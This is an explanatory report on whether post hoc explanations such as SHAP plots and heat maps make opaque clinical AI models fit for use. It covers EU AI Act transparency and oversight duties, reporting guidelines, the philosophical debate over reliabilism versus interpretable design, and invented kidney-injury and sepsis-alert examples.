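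The European Commission's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider, usually the developer, must give deployers instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy that users can expect, and known circumstances that could create risks.

The duties on explanation are more conditional. "Where applicable", the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and give information for interpreting that output. They must also describe any technical measures that help people interpret the output as part of human oversight. A provider that includes a SHAP display should therefore document it, but Article 13 does not require every system to have one. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision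 of Information*, an engineering guide, links explainability techniques to several of these duties. Using these techniques may help a provider comply, but does not prove that it has.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable them to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies
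- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use the system or to disregard its output.

A heat map could count as an interpretation tool, which is one item on this list. But if it makes clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, as some explanations did in the experiments described earlier, it works against another item. A provider that relies on heat maps for oversight therefore needs evidence from user tests that include wrong predictions.

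### The patient's right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the deployer. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

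This article does not cover most diagnostic software, which is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is in Annex III. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* lists the uses in Annex III that matter most for health: eligibility for public services including health care, pricing of life and health insurance, and emergency patient triage. In examples from the European Commission, a system that decides who is eligible for preventive screening is high-risk, but one that only identifies people who need preventive care is outside this category, provided that its output does not affect their access to that care.

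| System | Articles 13 and 14 apply from | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifier sold as a medical device | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Health insurance pricing | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Public authority's system for deciding eligibility for screening | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 | Yes |

A triage system can also be a medical device. The amended law gives no separate date for systems in both categories, so the provider of such a system should plan for the earlier of the two categories' dates.

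Where the right applies, the person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A SHAP plot covers only the model's part of the decision and does not describe the system's role. Suppose an insurer uses a model to estimate an applicant's costs, and an employee then sets the premium. To answer adequately, the insurer would have to explain what the model estimated, how the employee used the estimate, and what else affected the premium. The SHAP attributions could help identify the main elements if the insurer put them in plain language and named the reference group.

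The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. To do so, the applicant would need to see the data the insurer used, and might find a counterfactual more useful than a ranking.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. The research programme AlgoSoc takes this to mean that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, takes precedence. The relevant GDPR provisions mainly concern decisions made solely by automated means, so Article 86 matters most where a person makes the decision with a system's help.

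### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

The amendments contain two further provisions that could reduce the duties (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission may limit parts of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14, for products whose own safety law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits, so medical device makers do not yet know their exact duties. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the new rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers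 and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that define high-risk systems, and the exemption for existing systems applies to the whole Act. On a literal reading, patients would have no right under Article 86 concerning an insurer's pricing model that was on the market before 2 December 2027, unless its design changed significantly after that date. The right may therefore not yet be enforceable in practice.

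### TRIPOD+AI and FUTURE-AI

Journals and research groups have their own reporting standards, which are not legally binding. TRIPOD+AI, published by Gary Collins, Karel Moons and colleagues in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models. Although no item is specifically about post hoc explanations, several cover information that readers need to judge them, including how the researchers measured the predictors, how they built the model and whether their code is available.

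The most useful item for checking an explanation is the one on reporting the full model in enough detail to make predictions for new patients, for example through a formula, code or a programming interface, along with any restrictions on access. Readers with this access can rerun the model and test its explanation directly. Authors could complete the whole checklist without naming the reference group behind a SHAP plot, so they should also report the settings in Sarpong and Commey's checklist for attributions.

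FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline that Karim Lekadir and colleagues published in 2025, addresses explanations directly. Explainability is one of its six principles and has two recommendations:

1. During design, developers should establish with users and experts whether the tool needs explanations at all. If it does, they should define the goal, choose a suitable method and anticipate limitations such as over-reliance.
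2. Developers should then evaluate the explanations, first with computational tests of correctness and afterwards with users. The user tests should cover clinical performance as well as satisfaction and confidence.

This is more demanding than the legal texts, because a developer has to justify the explanation and test it instead of merely describing it.

### A documentation entry for one explanation

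One record can hold most of the information that these rules and guidelines call for about an explanation. The entry below is for an invented kidney-injury model whose SHAP plot helps pharmacists check the data behind an alert.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help the pharmacist find outdated drug records or doubtful blood results behind an alert |
| Model and output | Kidney model 2.3, boosted trees; predicted risk of kidney injury within 48 hours, in percentage points |
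| Method and version | Marginal SHAP values from interventional TreeSHAP; explanation module 1.4, with the software release and random seeds stored in the audit file |
| Reference group | 1,000 randomly chosen adult inpatients of this hospital from 2025, excluding dialysis patients; average predicted risk 6% |
| Display | Five largest groups of predictors, plus one bar for all others; date beside each blood result |
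| Tests passed | Planted rule: all values within 0.1 points of the correct ones. New reference samples: no displayed bar changed sign in 188 of 200 patients (94%; target 90%) |
| Tests failed | Measurement error: a 3% change in creatinine moved its bar by more than 5 points in 31 of 200 patients (15.5%; limit 5%). Comprehension: 9 of 24 pharmacists (37.5%; limit 10%) thought that stopping a drug would lower the risk by the length of its bar |
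| Not yet tested | Whether the plot affects pharmacists' accuracy when the model is wrong |
| Intended reader | Ward pharmacists who have completed the training; not patients |
| Conclusions it does not support | That the predicted risk is correct; that a drug caused or will cause kidney injury; that a drug with a small bar is safe; that stopping a drug would help |
| Legal status | United States: treated as a device because the alert is urgent. EU: medical device, with AI Act duties expected from 2 August 2028 |
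| Decision and review | Not released. Redesign the drug bars, repeat the failed tests and run the missing one. Repeat all tests after any change to the model, reference group or software |

The comprehension failure is the most serious because more than a third of the pharmacists drew a conclusion about treatment that the plot cannot support. A warning beneath the plot might help, but the team should not consider the problem solved until a new group of pharmacists passes the test. A plain list of the patient's drugs and blood results, with dates, might work just as well for this purpose, so the team should include it in the next test.

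## Deciding whether an explanation is enough

After testing and documenting an explanation, a hospital still has to decide whether to use the model. Developers often assume that adding a SHAP plot or a heat map solves the problem of an opaque model. Since about 2019, philosophers, doctors and computer scientists have argued over whether it does and, if not, what would be enough.

### The sufficiency claim

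The claim at issue is that an opaque model becomes fit for clinical use once its outputs come with post hoc explanations. It is easy to confuse with two other claims:

| Claim | Meaning | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Adding explanations makes an opaque model fit for use | A model with good explanations that is still unfit |
| Necessity | No opaque model is fit for use without explanations | An opaque model that is fit without them |
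| Usefulness | Explanations improve the development or use of some opaque models | Evidence that they improve nothing |

An explanation of a model's predictions is not enough to show that they are accurate. If a model always predicts twice the patient's true risk of sepsis, even exact SHAP values give no sign of the error. A better explanation method would not help, because the SHAP values in this example are already exact.

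A defender of the claim that an explanation is enough could restrict it to models that developers have already validated. But then much of the reason to trust the model comes from validation, and the explanation is one requirement among several. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) take this more modest view in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They defend explanations but say they cannot replace a rigorous evaluation of the model's performance.

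Few researchers say outright that an explanation is enough, but much published work gives that impression. For example, most of the sepsis studies counted in the first section included an explanation, but many offered little evidence that the predicted risks were right.

### False understanding

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that post hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. In their account, a second, simpler algorithm learns to imitate the opaque model's outputs, while the opaque model still makes the predictions. The imitation cannot be perfect, or the two would not differ. The explanations users receive may therefore not reflect how the opaque model made its predictions. Users may combine these explanations with their existing beliefs to form a convincing but wrong story,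 and become overconfident.

This description fits LIME but not marginal SHAP, whose values can be exact for a given reference group. Exact values can also create false understanding. In the earlier kidney example, the toxic drug had an attribution of 15 percentage points, but removing it lowered the predicted risk by 25 points. A doctor who read the plot correctly could still feel sure that removing the drug would lower the predicted risk by only 15 points.

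Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Christian Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, reply that an explanation can improve users' functional understanding (their grasp of how the system behaves) and make clinicians and AI more accurate together, even if it does not reproduce the model's exact reasoning. This is a good answer to anyone who demands an exact copy of the calculation, but it does not settle whether a SHAP plot provides functional understanding. The impossibility theorems show that attributions alone cannot guarantee knowledge of how the output responds to a change.

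Rerunning the model with different inputs does provide that knowledge, and Babic and colleagues recommend letting users do this. A display with a button that reruns the prediction without a given drug could therefore satisfy both sides. Babic and colleagues also accept that researchers may use approximations to form hypotheses or improve a system, but they object to regulators making explanations a condition of approval.

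Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, raise the related problem that a doctor who relies on a heat map needs a reason to believe that the program that produced it represents the model correctly. If nobody can inspect that program, the map does not supply the reason, and using another program to explain it would raise the same problem again.

Testing the explainer, for instance on a rule whose correct attributions are known, can stop this regress. But we then trust the explanation because tests showed the explainer to be reliable, and Durán and Jongsma recommend trusting the model itself on the same basis. The tests also show only that the explainer describes the model correctly, not that the model's predictions about patients are right.

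Babic and colleagues doubt supporters' frequent claim that explanations also make it easier to find out who or what caused a mistake, because an inexact explanation can mislead investigators and modern systems often have several opaque parts. For example, one network might search the clinical notes for signs of infection and pass its findings to a second model that predicts sepsis. A SHAP plot of the second model could show that "infection in notes" raised the predicted risk, but not why the first network found an infection there.

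### Judging an explanation for one patient

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods are unlikely to create trust, transparency or protection against bias when doctors make decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve these goals. In Cinà and colleagues' summary of the argument, users often can't tell whether an explanation for one patient is sensible, so they rely on intuition. This is less of a problem for explanations of a model's general behaviour. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, therefore recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

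Cinà and colleagues reply that the criticism applies mainly to images, because a single pixel has no meaning. A doctor who sees body mass index or glucose at the top of a plot knows what it means and can consider whether the output is sensible. Doctors already weigh conflicting evidence, as when a CT scan suggests an infection but the blood markers are normal, and an explanation could be one more piece of evidence. It might also lead a doctor to distrust a prediction if it shows that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless.

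An explanation is more useful for checking data and spotting gross errors than for judging the size of a risk. A plot with lactate (a blood marker of poor oxygen supply to the tissues) at the top looks equally sensible whether the predicted risk is 12% or 24%.

Joshua Hatherley took a more critical view of post hoc explanations four years before he defended them, writing with different co-authors. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) distinguish an explanation, which describes why a system reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. They complain that research on explainable AI rarely separates the two. A doctor who disagrees with a model needs a justification, and a list of influential features gives little reason to accept the model's judgement.

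### What a heat map leaves open

Grote's objections to heat maps would apply even if the maps were completely faithful to the network. The first is that they "tell clinicians where to look but not what to see". Suppose a map highlights the base of the left lung in a patient with a fever. The network may have detected pneumonia, fluid, collapsed tissue or the edge of a tube. The map helps a doctor who had overlooked the area, but it adds nothing for one who had already seen a shadow there and was unsure what it was.

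Cinà and colleagues concede this point about images. A person may recognise a kidney in the highlighted area without knowing whether the network recognised a kidney too. Heat maps may be more useful for teaching. Grote cites a 2020 study by Philipp Tschandl and colleagues in which medical students learned to notice cues they would otherwise have missed, although the researchers left open whether this reduces diagnostic errors.

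A second limit is that explanations of single cases do not show how the whole model works. Grote thinks clustering many maps would help somewhat, but the maps are coarse and do not show how the highlighted parts combine. Suppose 200 maps from a pneumonia classifier highlight both a cloudy area in the lung and the word "PORTABLE". The classifier might require both, or either might be enough. Developers can find out by covering one at a time, but not by collecting more maps. An explanation of the model may also fail to reveal threats outside it, such as a gradual change in the kinds of patients a hospital admits.

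The third difficulty is that medical knowledge is incomplete, which also makes it hard to judge unexpected variables in a model like the kidney-injury one. If a heat map highlights a region that doctors do not normally examine, the network may be relying on an artefact or may have found a real sign that people have missed. The explanation does not show which, and Grote warns that it may leave the doctor more uncertain than before. Comparing a model with medical knowledge works best where that knowledge is most complete, but doctors may have less need for the model in those areas.

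Defenders can point out that these are reasons to improve explanations. Grote mentions validating heat maps clinically and using methods that report their own uncertainty. He also accepts that several methods together might do better than one. But he doubts that busy clinicians could combine several kinds of explanation for each patient, and suspects the extra mental effort would lead to more mistakes.

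### What validation may leave uncontrolled

Cinà and colleagues argue that validation alone leaves some dangers uncontrolled, so AI needs more human oversight than other medical interventions. AI systems can be biased against groups of patients, rely on spurious patterns and become unreliable when the input data change. They can also spread to many hospitals very quickly.

They also point to the weaknesses of clinical trials, which are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients and can soon be out of date. It would therefore be unwise to start many trials of tools that nobody understands. In their view, explanations could help in three ways:

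- Developers could discard medically implausible models before a trial.
- Researchers could learn which patient characteristics to balance between the groups in a trial.
- Clinicians who notice an odd explanation could report it and so reveal a fault that affects many patients.

If a hospital replaces its laboratory equipment a year after a successful trial, the trial no longer fully describes the model in use. Such dangers are real, but that does not mean explanations would control them. There is good evidence that explanations help developers, who have used them to find serious shortcuts. The evidence that they help with single patients is weaker. In the biased-model experiment, most of the harm remained despite explanations, and in the cross-hospital study, explanations barely helped to detect false alarms. Regular checks against correct diagnoses would reveal a problem with the new laboratory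 equipment more directly.

Cinà and colleagues also compare explanations with p-values, a statistical measure that researchers often misuse but have not abandoned. The comparison supports training users better, but it is also a reason to doubt that an explanation is enough, because a small p-value from a badly designed trial does not show that a drug works.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control" in the first version of their article, but "a useful tool" in the published version. The first version also said that explanations lead developers to discard the vast majority of models before testing, while the published version says only that developers may discard models this way. The more cautious claims are easier to defend, but they support the view that explanations are useful, not that they are enough.

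### Reliabilism

Reliabilism is the view that a model's tested reliability, rather than an explanation, justifies relying on its output. Grote credits the philosopher Alex John London with first applying it to medical machine learning. London compares models with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that a treatment works is often better than the theory of why it works. Models should therefore be tested like other medical interventions, preferably in randomised trials. London, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues (2022), calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because less accurate predictions can harm patients.

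*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for prediction models. It argues that people find it hard not to read explanations causally. They may then trust a model too much because its explanation matches what they believe, or reject a good model because its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge, as the age pattern did in the simulation of hospital patients. The paper proposes basing trust on validation and on impact studies, which measure how a model affects the decisions doctors and patients make together.

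Durán and Jongsma defend a version called computational reliabilism. In this view, doctors may believe a model's results if a reliable process produced them, and a process is reliable if

P(next results are trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results are trustworthy | unreliable process that was right by luck)

They take four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. Their example is a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy, for which the indicators could mean the following:

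- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's answers with known solutions, and its doses with data from patients.
- **Robustness analysis.** They check whether the doses depend on an arbitrary modelling choice.
- **A history of successful and unsuccessful use.** They record how this system and similar ones have performed elsewhere.
- **Expert knowledge.** Cancer specialists judge whether the doses and the assumptions behind them are acceptable.

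Durán and Jongsma are less clear about whether transparency is needed. They say their view does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

Grote raises four objections to reliabilism, the first of which concerns distribution shift. The results of a good drug trial usually hold for similar patients elsewhere, but a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many photographs unusable for a model that detects diabetic eye disease, although it had outperformed specialists during training. A reliabilist can answer that each hospital should regularly test the model on its own patients. With 200 local cases of sepsis, for example, a hospital could estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about 6 percentage points. Explained models need the same local tests, so this objection does not favour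 post hoc explanations.

The second objection is that average performance does not show that a model is reliable for a particular patient. A model that is right for 90% of 1,000 patients could be right for 95% of 900 of them and 45% of the other 100. Testing subgroups separately would expose this difference if the developers chose the right subgroups. An explanation might suggest which subgroups to test, but it would not measure the model's error in them.

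Grote's third objection is that London's approach leaves clinicians with little to do except defer to the model. Durán and Jongsma avoid part of this problem by distinguishing believing a prediction from deciding how to act on it. In their example, an algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction as reliable and still disagree about treatment, so doctors still have to use their own judgment.

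The separation does not show a doctor when to reject the prediction. One good reason to reject it is that the doctor knows something relevant that is missing from the model's inputs, such as that a patient's heart is beating fast because of pain. To recognise such a case, the doctor needs to know which data the model uses, and a list of inputs can provide this without attributions.

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They distinguish being justified in believing a result from being justified in acting on it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge a common worry that reliability may be necessary but not sufficient for trust.

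Finally, Grote considers the criteria of computational reliabilism too vague. The inequality sets no minimum standard. If an unreliable alert is right 10% of the time, an alert that is right 12% of the time satisfies the inequality. This is a serious gap, but hospitals can fill it by deciding, before they test the model, what accuracy, calibration and robustness are good enough for a particular use.

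Other authors take positions between the two camps. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that neither explanations of individual decisions nor high accuracy fully addresses the concerns of medical professionals. They propose institutional explanations, which give professionals reasons to rely on a system in their own setting. *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* combines practical, deliberately incomplete explanations with thorough validation in real clinical settings. In a review of the debate, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) find the case against autonomous opaque systems compelling, but not the case against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

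### Interpretable design

The third option is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. Its best-known advocate is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. Developers make a model interpretable by constraining it, for example by limiting the number of predictors, adding up each predictor's separate effect, or requiring that the predicted risk never fall as a certain predictor increases. Grote describes plain regressions and decision trees as having strong interpretability by design, and neural networks with interpretable parts as having moderate interpretability by design.

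An interpretable model avoids one source of misunderstanding, because its explanation is the calculation itself. The model can still be badly calibrated, fail at another hospital or lead readers to mistake predictors for causes.

Rudin disputes the common assumption among researchers that making a model interpretable generally reduces its accuracy. The objection applies especially to data made up of meaningful variables, such as health records. Interpretability may even improve accuracy, because developers who understand a model's results can correct the data and build a better version. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model by Benjamin Letham and others that matched the most accurate machine learning methods and was as easy to read as a conventional score. Babic and colleagues agree that simple models can do well with a modest number of structured predictors, but expect them to be less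 accurate with images and genetic sequences.

Grote adds that the best scores on a public test dataset may partly reflect its peculiarities. A simpler model could score lower on that dataset and still perform more consistently across hospitals. He admits that this argument is empirical and that new models could refute it. Developers of an opaque model should therefore also build an interpretable one for the same task and report both results. Hatherley and colleagues explain in their 2022 paper that Rudin would allow an opaque model in high-stakes settings only if no interpretable one can match its accuracy.

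Images are the hardest case, because a short list of pixels would mean nothing to a doctor. One solution is BagNets, neural networks that score small patches of an image and combine the scores with a linear formula. The patch scores provide a faithful heat map, although it shows only where the evidence is. Grote reports that BagNets came close to the best networks on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs.

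The mammography network that Alina Barnett, Rudin and colleagues published in 2021 goes a step further. It decides whether a breast lesion is malignant by comparing it with typical examples:

1. Radiologists outline the margins of lesions in some of the training images.
2. The network learns typical margins from these examples, and a penalty during training discourages it from using irrelevant parts of the image.
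3. For a new mammogram, it highlights the relevant region and compares it with the typical margins.
4. It bases the estimated probability of malignancy on how closely they match.

A radiologist can therefore see which known kind of margin the network matched to the image, and disagree if the match is poor. This partly answers Grote's complaint that heat maps do not show people what to see.

The network's AUROC was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for radiologists. Grote describes this as close, but the network would misorder about 16% of random pairs of one positive and one negative case, compared with 9% for the radiologists. Grote also notes that it is unclear how the network compares with an unconstrained one, so we don't know how much the interpretable design reduces accuracy. It is also unknown whether the design reduces diagnostic errors in practice or would work for diseases whose visual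 signs are poorly understood.

The line between built-in and post hoc explanations is also blurred. Grote asks whether it matters if developers build an attention map into the last layers of a network or add it afterwards. Similarly, people usually produce a class activation map after training, but in many networks it is part of the calculation of the score. Faithfulness depends on whether the network needs the displayed quantities to reach its output, not on when someone decided to display them.

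People may also fail to use an interpretable model's transparency. Grote cites experiments in which participants struggled to find errors even in quite simple models because they had too much information to process. A decision tree with hundreds of branches can be as hard to check as an opaque model. An interpretable model for busy staff therefore also has to be short, and developers should test whether its users notice mistakes.

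### Why a less accurate model may help more patients

Hatherley and colleagues argue in the 2022 paper that a less accurate interpretable model may sometimes serve patients better than a more accurate opaque one. The benefit depends on what clinicians do with the output:

patients helped = patients correctly identified in time × share for whom staff act × share who benefit from the action

Accuracy affects only the first factor. Research on algorithm aversion shows that people often reject good algorithmic advice, particularly if they are experts, have seen the algorithm make a mistake or find it opaque. Doctors may therefore ignore an accurate model, in which case it helps nobody. Hatherley and colleagues add that some clinicians care less about accuracy than about understanding the output. For example, some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas, which they would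 then judge themselves.

This is a good reply to London, because better predictions do not automatically improve patients' health. But it shows only that an interpretable model could do better, and Hatherley and colleagues do not present a trial in which one did. The argument from aversion also has a problem, because if people reject models that merely *seem* opaque, a reassuring but unfaithful explanation could increase acceptance just as well. Greater acceptance helps patients only if staff mostly follow the advice when it is right.

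### A sepsis alert with a SHAP plot

Suppose a vendor offers a hospital an alert for ward patients who may soon develop sepsis. The model consists of boosted trees and had an AUROC of 0.86 at the hospital that supplied the training data. Each alert comes with a SHAP plot. For one patient, the predicted risk is 24%, compared with an average of 4% in the reference group:

| Predictor | Attribution |
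|---|---|
| High lactate | +8 points |
| Fast breathing | +5 points |
| Blood culture ordered | +4 points |
| High temperature | +2 points |
| All others | +1 point |

Under the sufficiency claim, the hospital could switch the alert on. The other positions would demand more:

| Position | What it would demand before use | Role of the SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | Evidence of safety and effectiveness with the intended users, from a clinical trial if the risk is high | Not a requirement; the option to change inputs and rerun the model may help more |
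| Ghassemi and colleagues | Rigorous internal and external validation | A tool for audits, not for decisions about single patients |
| Cinà and colleagues | Thorough evaluation, trained users and a reason for choosing SHAP | One piece of evidence for clinicians and a way to notice faults |
| London | A comparison with current care, preferably a randomised trial that measures patients' health | None required |
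| Durán and Jongsma | Evidence on all four indicators, and doctors who decide about treatment with the patient | At most, one further sign of reliability |
| *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* | Validation and an impact study | None required, and possibly misleading |
| Rudin | Proof that no interpretable model is as accurate | No substitute for an interpretable model |
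| Grote | Evidence that the model works in this hospital and helps clinicians decide; preferably an interpretable model | Useful for finding glaring errors |

The plot does contain a useful clue. Doctors order a blood culture when they already suspect an infection, so the model may be repeating their suspicion instead of warning them. The plot can't show how often this happens, so the hospital runs the model on the records of 10,000 past ward stays, 300 of which included sepsis. It also tests an interpretable score with eight measurements and no information about doctors' orders, and a version of the vendor's model retrained without such orders. All three are set to flag 1,200 stays. The invented results are:

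| Model | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged before anyone ordered a culture |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's model | 240 (80%) | 90 (30%) |
| Interpretable score | 210 (70%) | 120 (40%) |
| Vendor's model without orders | 225 (75%) | 132 (44%) |

The original model finds the most cases but gives the fewest early warnings. The retrained model gives 12 more early warnings than the score, so a reliabilist would probably prefer it, subject to a trial. Rudin would first ask whether a better interpretable model could give as many. Hatherley and colleagues' argument depends on what the staff do. If they act on 60% of the retrained model's early warnings, about 79 patients receive earlier treatment. The score would match this if staff acted on 66% of its early warnings. Only a study with the hospital's own staff can show whether they would act on that share, and it should also count the patients who receive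 antibiotics without needing them.

The hospital can combine most of these demands. It could use data from newer patients to compare the retrained model with the score, check calibration and performance in important subgroups, and run both models in the background without showing alerts. It could then have staff test the better one with and without an explanation. If the plot makes staff more likely to accept false alarms, the hospital can drop the plot and keep the model, but keeping the plot will not make up for a model that is inaccurate or badly calibrated.

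The answer could change if the hospital used the same risk estimates to decide who gets the last intensive care bed. Babic and colleagues accept opaque models for many diagnostic tasks, but not for distributing scarce treatment, such as places on dialysis machines. In those cases, patients and staff should know the rules in advance, even if an interpretable model is somewhat less accurate. A SHAP plot produced after the decision would not give them those rules, because it describes only one result.
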